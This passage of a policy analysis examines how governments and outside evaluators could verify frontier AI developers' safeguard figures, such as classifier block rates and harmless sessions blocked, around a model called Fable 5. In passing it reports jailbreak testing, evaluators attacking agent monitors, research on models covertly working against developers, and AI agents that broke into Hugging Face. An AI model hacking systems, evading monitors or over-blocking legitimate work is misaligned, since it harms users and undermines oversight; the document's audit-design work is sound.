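A framework that Senator Maria Cantwell published on October 7 would come closer to covering safeguard metrics. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, developers would have to report failures of critical safeguards, and government and independent experts would test models continuously. The reporting requirement could cover a serious jailbreak even before anyone was hurt.

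Tam reports in *United States* that none of these proposals had become law by late November. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Power over records and skill in testing

A public body needs a legal right to the developer's logs and people who can analyze data to recount a fallback rate. Finding what the safeguards miss requires people who can break them and judge whether the model's answers would help an attacker. The EU AI Office is strongest at recounting, and the British and American institutes are strongest at finding misses.

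| Body | Can it demand records? | Access to models and safeguards | Staff or budget | Does it publish results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, backed by fines | Can require access | Over 140 staff, over 40 on AI safety | No known report on a deployed model's safeguards |
| UK AISI | No | By agreement with developers | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Research and some tests, with other findings in developers' documents |
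| CAISI (US) | No | By agreement, including models with reduced safeguards | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Assessments reportedly stopped in June 2026 |
| Illinois emergency management agency | Receives redacted audit reports | None | Fees from large developers | Yearly summary from 2029 |
| California agencies | Receive incident and risk reports | None | Auditor registry estimated at $5–10 million a year | Yearly incident summary and auditor criteria |
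| New York's AI office | Receives incident reports | None | No figure published | Yearly report |

Pisonero Hernández gives the staff figures for the AI Office in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and adds that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. According to Arab 48, the office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 experts. Mätzler reports that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

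The AI Office has enough people to do part of an audit. In the hypothetical month, two experts would each label 400 blocked sessions. At ten minutes a session, this would take about 133 hours in total, less than a month's work for one person. The AI Office could repeat the labeling for several developers every quarter, although it would probably need outside biologists.

Rare misses are harder to find. A safety unit of 40 people would need about nine months to label enough sessions to rule out more than ten misses in a single month of one product's use. More staff wouldn't solve this, so the AI Office would have to use targeted searches and adversarial testing, which depend more on skill than on headcount.

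UK AISI has that skill. Its testers took hours to find a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked for single requests. But it has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model or its logs. If Anthropic stopped cooperating, UK AISI would have only the API access that everyone else has. Developers have good reasons to cooperate, since a government test is useful publicity and may find flaws before attackers do, but those reasons are weaker when the developer expects a bad result.

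CAISI, which is part of the US government, is in a similar position. The government can force a developer to withdraw a product more easily than CAISI can check a figure the developer has published about it. The export controls that took Fable 5 off the market didn't give CAISI a right to inspect the classifier logs.

State agencies can't currently test models or inspect classifier logs. Illinois gives its emergency management agency no right to do either. The audit report may also be redacted, so only the private auditor and the developer would see all of the evidence. The agency does have reliable funding, because large developers share the cost of running the system. In California, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated a cost of $5–10 million a year, but that figure was for an earlier version of the law and covers the administration of auditors,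 so it wouldn't pay for testing.

### Should governments do the checking?

The best argument for government verification is that a public body can have powers no private auditor has. A developer can end a private auditor's contract or withhold material from the auditor, but it risks a fine if it refuses the AI Office access for an evaluation. A public body also doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract. Illinois could pay for government audits from the fees it already plans to collect.

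Governments are also better placed to judge the most dangerous requests. An agency with access to classified information can tell whether an answer about nuclear weapons reveals something new, which is one reason Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with a government agency. Most private auditors couldn't judge this and shouldn't hold the material they would need to do so. A single public body could also apply the same definitions to every developer, which the accounting firms didn't do for online platforms.

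The most common objection, that public bodies lack the staff, may also be the easiest to overcome. A government that can afford a few dozen more specialists can run recounts and regularly attack the safeguards. Competitive pay is difficult to offer because AI developers recruit the same people, but the AI Office can partly get around this by appointing outside experts for each evaluation.

Political pressure is harder to remove. The June suspension went ahead even though, by Anthropic's account, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor because, according to CNA, the administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February. None of this proves politics drove the decision on Fable 5, but readers would have reason to wonder whether politics had influenced a harsh government opinion on Anthropic's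 safeguards or a generous one on a competitor's.

The pressure can also favor the whole industry. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign competitors may not want to publish bad news about their safeguards. European officials could instead be tempted to publicize such news, since most of the leading developers are foreign.

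Secrecy is a problem even when nobody applies pressure. The Commission declined to comment on which versions of the models are available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers from its freedom of information law. Officials have good reason to keep the details of a working jailbreak secret, because publishing them would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the number of blocked sessions, the share that were harmless, or the hours a red team spent. A law could require the public body to publish these figures and let it withhold the prompts.

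More money would help with capacity and a duty to publish would help with secrecy, but neither would make an agency independent of the government that appoints its leaders. Relying on one government's opinion would therefore be unwise, particularly for a figure as uncertain as recall. Either government would find it much harder to suppress or exaggerate a finding that testers in two countries had reached separately. By June, UK AISI had already tested Fable 5's safeguards and could probably have given a second opinion on the Amazon technique, but no law required anyone to ask for one.

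## Which private evaluators can check, and how independent are they?

No private evaluator has publicly reported checking how often an AI developer's safeguards block real customers, though outside organizations have tested models, reviewed developers' risk reports and investigated incidents. The nearest precedent is EY's 2022 opinion on Meta's content moderation figures. An audit of fallback logs requires both an accountant's methods and the expertise to judge whether a question about a virus was dangerous, and none of the candidates is strong in both.

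### The candidates

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its *Featured Research* lists model evaluations going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and a March 2026 exercise in which METR attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. That exercise tested a safeguard, but the safeguard monitors agents inside the company, not paying customers.

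METR has also worked with real logs. With Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. An auditor of fallback logs should expect similar gaps and test for them before counting anything.

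The volume of material was also a problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the researchers' admission that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

The other safety organizations are more specialized. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Its staff could probably label blocked biology sessions well. Faculty, the consulting company Accenture's AI business, is working with Anthropic on a partnership that would include model evaluations and adversarial testing.

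Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, should verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. Apollo designed this approach for models that scheme, but it would work just as well for a claim like "fallback in under 5% of sessions".

Vals AI counted Fable 5.1's fallbacks, but only on benchmark tasks. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the test settings.

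The large accounting firms know how to test records and sign an audit opinion. But EY, KPMG and Deloitte gave no assurance on platforms' algorithms in their European audits, and they would have to hire experts to label sessions. University groups have built statistical tests to identify which model answered, and academics reviewed Facebook's metrics in 2018 and 2019. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators of all kinds often get limited access, information and time.

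| Candidate | Relevant experience | Access to private information | Who pays | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Model tests, risk-report reviews, logs of one incident | Close to an employee's at Anthropic, one training run at OpenAI | Donors; developers supply access and tokens | No veto at Anthropic, but narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Biological and chemical risks | Narrow, at Anthropic | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval |
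| Apollo Research | Hidden misbehavior by models | Selected models, data and staff at OpenAI | Unclear | Two reports, with redactions |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Model evaluations, adversarial testing | Still under discussion in the fall | Unclear | Still under discussion in the fall |
| Vals AI | Fallback counts on benchmarks | None known | Unclear | Publishes its own results |
| Accounting firms | Audits of platforms' figures | Set by contract or law | The audited company | The client usually publishes the opinion |
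| University groups | Statistical tests, reviews of metrics | Usually none | Mostly grants | Free, unless a contract limits it |

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how a newer organization, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used secure hardware to test Google's Gemini without seeing the model's weights or letting Google read the test questions. The test went well beyond the earlier trial with GPT-2, but it measured answers to chosen questions, not live use. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned only that the method works.

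### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing audits of different depth, from time-limited audits of one system to continuous verification. Some of its authors work at METR, Apollo and AVERI, which would carry out many of these audits, so they have an interest in developers adopting the scheme.

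| Level | Access and duration | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited period, mostly with information the company supplies | The system has the reported properties, if the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | More private information and a review of risks across the company | The claims hold up with less reliance on the company's word |
| AAL-3 | Deeper checks that take fewer assumptions for granted; not yet feasible | The claims hold up under closer scrutiny, but serious deception remains possible |
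| AAL-4 | The deepest access, with continuous checks; not yet feasible | The company isn't deceiving the auditor about anything material |

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

An audit of fallback logs would need the kind of evidence AAL-2 calls for. At AAL-1, an auditor might simply recount the events in a file the developer supplied, and the resulting 4.0% would be no more reliable than the file. The planted requests, the comparison with billing records and the unannounced checks of the running classifier all make the auditor less dependent on the developer's word.

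But AAL-2 also involves reviewing risks across the whole company, while a fallback audit examines one claim about one product. A developer that called its fallback audit "AAL-2" would give customers the impression that someone had also checked its security and its safety decisions. The auditor should state in its opinion that it had AAL-2 access for this claim only.

The levels also differ from the accountants' terms. An auditor could give reasonable assurance on a block rate and still fall well short of AAL-4, because reasonable assurance doesn't rule out a well-planned fraud. Reasonable assurance is probably enough for a fallback rate, since a developer falsifying one would have to keep several sets of records consistent and would gain only a slightly better marketing figure. Deception would do far more harm in a claim that a classifier stops a model from helping with biological weapons,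 so readers have better reason to want the higher levels for that claim.

### Anthropic's three tiers of access

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic described three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the first tier, including SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators may criticize them in public. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights, and their access is close to an employee's.

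METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it can't veto publication but can require redactions in "narrow, predefined categories" (translated from Spanish). Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, since a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

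Infobae also lists four conditions that Anthropic says evaluators of frontier models must meet: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. First-tier evaluators don't have that freedom to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review, so the first tier may be a trial period. Until SecureBio can publish freely, readers of its reviews can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher one.

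### What METR can check without customer data

Customer data is off limits to METR, as are legally privileged information and the models' architecture. However, news reports differ on whether METR can see customer data. An earlier Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* both list it among the things Anthropic can redact from METR's reports. If so, METR might be able to read customer data as long as it didn't publish it. The later Reuters story says METR can't see it at all, and Infobae also reports that Anthropic's staff may not share it.

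If the later story is right, much of what METR could check depends on what Anthropic counts as customer data. If the term covers only the content of conversations, METR could still use event records, which give the time, product surface and outcome of each request. It could confirm that 40,000 of the 1,000,000 sessions in the invented month contained a block. But it couldn't read any of the 400 sampled sessions, so as far as METR could tell, the safeguards might have interrupted anywhere from zero to 40,000 harmless sessions. It also couldn't search the unblocked sessions for harmful requests.

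If event records count as customer data too, METR would see only totals. It could inspect Anthropic's counting code and run it on made-up test logs that contain a known number of blocks. It could also write its own program for Anthropic to run on the real logs, as researchers did at Dailymotion.

Planted requests avoid the restriction, because METR would be the customer. METR could even use them to check an AI judge on conversations it isn't allowed to read. Suppose it writes 200 harmless and 200 harmful sessions, and Anthropic's judge labels 190 of the harmless ones and 20 of the harmful ones as harmless. The judge then sorts the 40,000 real blocked sessions and reports that 74% were harmless. Correcting for its errors gives:

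(0.74 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.75

The corrected share is about 75%, plus or minus three percentage points. METR would get this figure without reading any customer conversations. But planted sessions are probably tidier than real ones, so the judge may make more mistakes on real traffic.

Excluding customer data is easy to defend, since Anthropic's customers never agreed to let METR read their work. But it means somebody else would have to label the real sessions. METR could examine the code and plant the requests, and an accounting firm could hire biologists and security experts to read the sample under strict confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues suggest such consortia when no single organization has all the expertise.

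Some security professionals doubt that the METR team is large enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a frontier AI lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about auditing the whole company, but a fallback audit is much smaller. Its 133 hours of labeling would come to about 22 hours for each of six people.

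### What METR has published about Anthropic

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish on time, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters.

On November 5, METR published its next major report on Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. It analyzed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work had begun well before the embedding program and was separate from it. The report therefore shows what METR can do with deep access, but it did not result from the October agreement.

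Scripps News reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on those points.

Redactions should be less of a problem for a block rate, which reveals little about how a model works. Anthropic might object to publishing how its traffic divides between biology, coding and other subjects, because competitors would want that information. An auditor could publish the block rate for each subject without the traffic shares.

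METR has publicly criticized Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covered automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the simplest fear, that a developer will drop an evaluator after one bad review.

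### What OpenAI has agreed with its assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces many of the agreements' terms.

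| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a broader test of monitoring is not yet final |
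| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these assessments covers how often OpenAI's safeguards block customers or what they miss in live use. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. Its general guidance on outside evaluations also leaves little room for block rates. It defines safeguard performance as robustness against an attack or an unwanted behavior, so a classifier that blocked every request would do extremely well.

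Researchers have mostly criticized how little the assessors can see. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, calls the program far from independent.

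Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would cause particular trouble in an audit of logs. If an engineer told an auditor that blocks on one cloud platform never reach the logs, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, the auditor would need other records to prove it, and those may not exist. Without them, the auditor could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited the conclusions.

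OpenAI's customers still have no outside check on how often its safeguards stop legitimate work. The company could fairly answer that the four agreements are a first phase, and that rates affecting customers matter less than the risk of a model trying to escape control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that further embedded work will follow.

### Who decides what evaluators can publish?

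Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But according to two people who spoke to Reuters, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. By October 8, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said the evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't want the right to approve the full text, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without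 the developer's consent. "Confidential" can cover a great deal, so such a clause could work like a veto.

Evaluators may also soften a report without being ordered to. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, the report omitted nothing important to their conclusions. To their credit, they also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced what they drafted and redacted. Their disclosure is the best available evidence that dependence on future invitations affects what evaluators write.

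The treatment of employees matters too, because auditors need staff who are willing to explain the records. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR report. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The three argue that OpenAI's new agreements with assessors make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

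OpenAI may have had a valid complaint about confidentiality, and the researchers may also be right about the agreements. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees could now reasonably hesitate to tell an auditor about a problem in the logs.

METR avoids one common source of pressure by refusing payment for its risk assessments. It relies on donations, but developers including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access and tokens for its evaluations and research. A developer that withdrew these could make much of METR's work impossible, even though METR could still pay its staff. Audits of fallback logs need few tokens, so for these audits METR would depend on developers mainly for permission.

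### Do companies act on outside findings?

An independent audit is of limited use if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines 449 evaluation reports from governments, universities and evaluation organizations. The researchers classified 211 of the reports' 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models as adverse, meaning they might point to a real safety hazard, and judged 179 of those to be significant risks.

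For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had to credit the outside finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form of policy, but only one case led to binding action.

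Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings that received no public response. Developers often fix problems without announcing it, and may not want to tell attackers what was wrong. If they had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the share of findings with some response would rise from 14% to 57%. Neither the study nor customers can distinguish a quiet fix from no fix.

This suggests adding a follow-up to audits of safeguard metrics. If the auditor found that the developer's logs had missed every block on one platform, the developer would publish its correction by a fixed date, and the auditor would check it. The follow-up would cost little compared with the audit and would answer the question that Belfer's researchers couldn't.

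### Four remedies and their weaknesses

Most proposals for making evaluators more independent aim to reduce developers' control over evaluators' income. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small and easily become dependent on the companies they assess. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. As a better model, they point to TÜV, the German inspection system, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after an explosion in 1865.

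AI developers could apply the same idea by paying into a common fund that pays the auditors. No developer could then punish a critical auditor by cutting its fee. But developers who control the fund may all prefer lenient audits. The boiler owners had a strong interest in strict inspections because a faulty boiler could destroy their own premises, whereas a request that slips past an AI safeguard mostly harms people outside the company. The fund would therefore need a board that developers don't control, and a compulsory fee so that an unhappy member couldn't leave.

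If a third party assigned auditors, developers could not choose friendly ones. This matters because companies can replace strict auditors, as X did after the first European platform audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Developers will object that assignment forces them to open their most sensitive systems to people they didn't choose and may not trust. Qualified auditors are also scarce. Reuters reports that the talks included a possible ban on evaluators working inside two developers at once. If six developers insisted on this, the assigning body would need at least six qualified teams, and with only six it would have no real choice among them. The ban would also make it harder for one auditor to apply the same definitions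 to several companies.

A voluntary system is also limited because even an assigned auditor needs the developer to agree to give it access. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knows about the July hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise.

Banning auditors from owning equity in the companies they check would exclude some of the best candidates, who used to work for developers and know how classifier logs work. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees usually can't cash out their shares right away. Letting them audit only other companies wouldn't fully solve the problem, because someone with Anthropic shares could also profit from a harsh audit opinion on OpenAI. Former employees who still hold shares could help design the methods, as long as they took no part in any opinion.

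Common standards are the remedy that has advanced furthest. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the Forum published its first standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. The Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), says frontier developers shouldn't own or govern the evaluators they embed, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. It also asks each developer to embed several organizations and let them publish their disagreements.

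Large consulting and accounting firms could struggle to meet the condition on other business. Accenture and the biggest auditors sell many services, and under the letter any sizable contract with Anthropic would disqualify them as its evaluator. The letter also rules out evaluators that a developer owns, but not ones it has tried to buy. This could be a concern with Goodfire, since thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

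In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves much larger gaps. By his reading, its employment check misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and AEF-1 allows the evaluators' donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented example, an evaluator's sister, who works at the company he is assessing, offers him a job there at four times his salary during the assessment. The Forum's members have an interest in standards they can easily meet, and its chair now has an agreement with OpenAI.

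The Forum could close several of these gaps by rewriting the standard to require that evaluators disclose any work for the developer in the past two years, refuse its job offers until a year after the report, and publish their main donors' holdings in AI companies. METR would have to meet the last requirement too, because it relies on donors instead of developers' fees.

An evaluator who wants access again next year has a reason to be lenient this year, even if nobody involved owns shares in the developer or has received a job offer from it. Bak-Coleman calls this pressure "future access as a lever". Disclosure rules can't remove it while developers choose their evaluators. Removing it would require a legal duty to admit an auditor every year, like the one that begins in Illinois in 2028, and someone other than the developer would have to assign the auditor.

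## How often should the figures be published?

In the 84 days after Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026, Anthropic announced four changes to its safeguards, an average of one every three weeks. A published figure can therefore go out of date within three weeks, and customers keep relying on it until the next one is published.

### The pace of change

| Date | What changed | Time until the next change |
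|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch | 2 days |
| June 11 | Hidden limits on frontier model development became visible fallbacks | 20 days, nearly all during the suspension |
| July 1 | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | 37 days |
| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | 25 days |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with looser rules on searching code for vulnerabilities | |

A report on the second quarter of 2026 would have covered only the three days of sales before the suspension. A report on the third quarter would have averaged the figures for three sets of safeguards, which were in force for 37, 25 and 30 days. A yearly audit that examined one month closely would have covered one or two of the five sets, and Anthropic would already have deleted most of the conversations from the others.

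The dates of changes are approximate. According to the notice that Willison reproduces, the June change was due to start rolling out that week. Anthropic dates the biology update to August 6 on its help page, a day before the announcement. In July, Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products before it returned to the cloud platforms, so a log of changes needs a separate date for each product and platform.

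Anthropic planned some of these changes well in advance. It worked on the new biology classifier for several weeks, and had told Axios in June that it was starting out conservatively and working to improve, so it had time to measure fallback rates before and after the update. But the July classifier took less than three weeks, while Fable 5 was off the market, so any reporting rule has to allow for emergencies.

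### How long a change stays hidden

Suppose a developer reports at fixed intervals and changes its classifier at a random moment. Readers wait, on average, half the interval plus the time it takes to publish. For quarterly reports that come out 60 days after the quarter ends, the wait is:

91 / 2 + 60 ≈ 105 days

At Fable 5's pace, Anthropic would have made about five more changes by then.

| Schedule | Time to publish | Average wait | Longest wait |
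|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 60 days | 243 days | 425 days |
| Every six months | 30 days | 121 days | 212 days |
| Quarterly | 60 days | 105 days | 151 days |
| Monthly | 10 days | 25 days | 40 days |
| Weekly | 2 days | 5 to 6 days | 9 days |

Publishing each report sooner can help more than reporting more often. Cutting the time to publish a quarterly report from 60 days to 10 shortens the average delay between an event and its publication by 50 days, while reporting twice as often shortens it by about 23.

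The table understates the delay, because a change may barely show in the first report that covers it. If the block rate rises from 4% to 5% ten days before the end of a quarter, the quarterly average rises only to about 4.1%. The first report on a quarter entirely under the new classifier comes out, on average, 197 days after the change (91 / 2 + 91 + 60). If a notice were published on the day of the change, readers would learn of the change immediately but would still have to wait for the new rate.

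### What each figure costs to produce

Once a developer has a counting program, running it on another month of event records takes little staff time. In the invented month, with about 33,000 sessions a day, chance alone would rarely move the daily block rate by more than about 0.2 percentage points, so the developer could detect a rise from 4% to 5% from a single day's records.

Anyone working from a sample, such as researchers with donated logs, needs much more data. The number of sessions required in each period is:

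n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The researchers would need about 6,700 sessions from before the change and 6,700 from after it.

The developer can do better by replaying the same sessions through the old and new classifiers. If the new classifier blocks everything the old one did plus another 1% of sessions, a replay of 1,000 sessions will show about ten extra blocks. A replay also separates the classifier's effect from changes in traffic, such as a surge of biology questions before school exams. But it can't show how users would have continued after a block.

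Error rates take more work to measure, because labeling 400 blocked sessions takes two experts about 133 hours in total. A monthly sample of that size could detect a fall from 75% to 65% in the share of blocked sessions that are harmless, which requires about 330 labeled sessions in each period. Detecting a fall to 70% requires about 1,250 in each period, or roughly three months of labeling. A weekly figure from 100 sessions would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points in either direction, and most of the weekly change would be noise.

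Adversarial tests take the longest. UK AISI warned against reading much into its two days of testing Fable 5, and a full campaign of planning, attacks and scoring can easily take weeks. Outside reviews of documents are also slow. METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report on May 8, 73 days after the report's date. If Anthropic had reported quarterly, its next report would have been due 18 days after that review.

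### The schedules Anthropic follows

Developers publish most of their safeguard test results in system cards when they release a model. Only one of Fable 5's four changes, the one in September, came with a new model and a new card. If developers published figures only at release, a biologist would have had to wait until September to read about the August update.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports on its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication.

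Anthropic has met both limits, though narrowly. Its first report dates from February 24, 2026, and its second came out on August 14, ten days before the six-month deadline. The second report covers the period to July 15, 30 days before publication, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) writes that this delay would have seemed fine a year ago but now seems like quite a while.

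The biology update illustrates his point. Anthropic announced it a week before publishing the August report, but after that report's coverage date. The policy allowed Anthropic to wait until the third report to cover it. That report was due by mid-February 2027, six months after the change.

The risk reports also have a different purpose. In the first one, Anthropic said it concentrated on a small number of catastrophic risks. The policy calls for a discussion of the safeguards' effectiveness but doesn't require a block rate or recall. The main threats it covers are biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Thezvi finds it odd that cyberattacks aren't among them. Anthropic could therefore comply with the policy without mentioning the classifier that interrupted programmers in July.

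In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research institute, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees parts of Anthropic's governance, can request an outside review of a risk report, but it didn't do so in August. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that a report came out on time but wouldn't check whether its conclusions were right.

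An earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to test its models every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Doubling the interval was a large response to a three-day delay. Avoiding rushed work is still a sound reason for a longer interval when tests depend on skilled people, but it doesn't apply to counts that a program can produce overnight.

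### Reports triggered by a change

Anthropic's policy also requires extra reports between the regular ones. The company must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models already analyzed. A new classifier on an existing model, like the ones from July and August, triggers neither requirement. The policy generally has Anthropic report changes to its safeguards in the next risk report.

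Safeguard metrics need triggers of their own. A reasonable list would be:

- a change to a classifier, its cut-off or its rules that moves the block rate in any restricted area by more than a tenth in a replay
- a change to the fallback model, or to the groups of customers who get looser safeguards
- the discovery that a safeguard or its logs had stopped working on any channel
- a jailbreak in the top two levels of the draft severity scale.

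The limit of one-tenth should apply to the total change since the last notice, because a developer could otherwise split one large change into several small ones. For a planned change, the developer would publish a notice on the day it takes effect and the new figures within 30 days. In an emergency, the notice could follow within a week. Anthropic's dated note on its help page is a simple version of such a notice, and adding a version number and the replay result would take little more work.

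### Continuous monitoring and live dashboards

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them changes. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance, review major changes as they happen, and use automated monitoring for fast-changing matters such as API behavior.

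Under that rule, an opinion on Fable 5's block rate in July would have lapsed on August 7, possibly before the auditor had finished writing it. An opinion on the counting method would be more useful, because the method changes less often. The developer could then publish a new rate every month using the audited method, while the auditor's software checked that the counting program was still the approved one.

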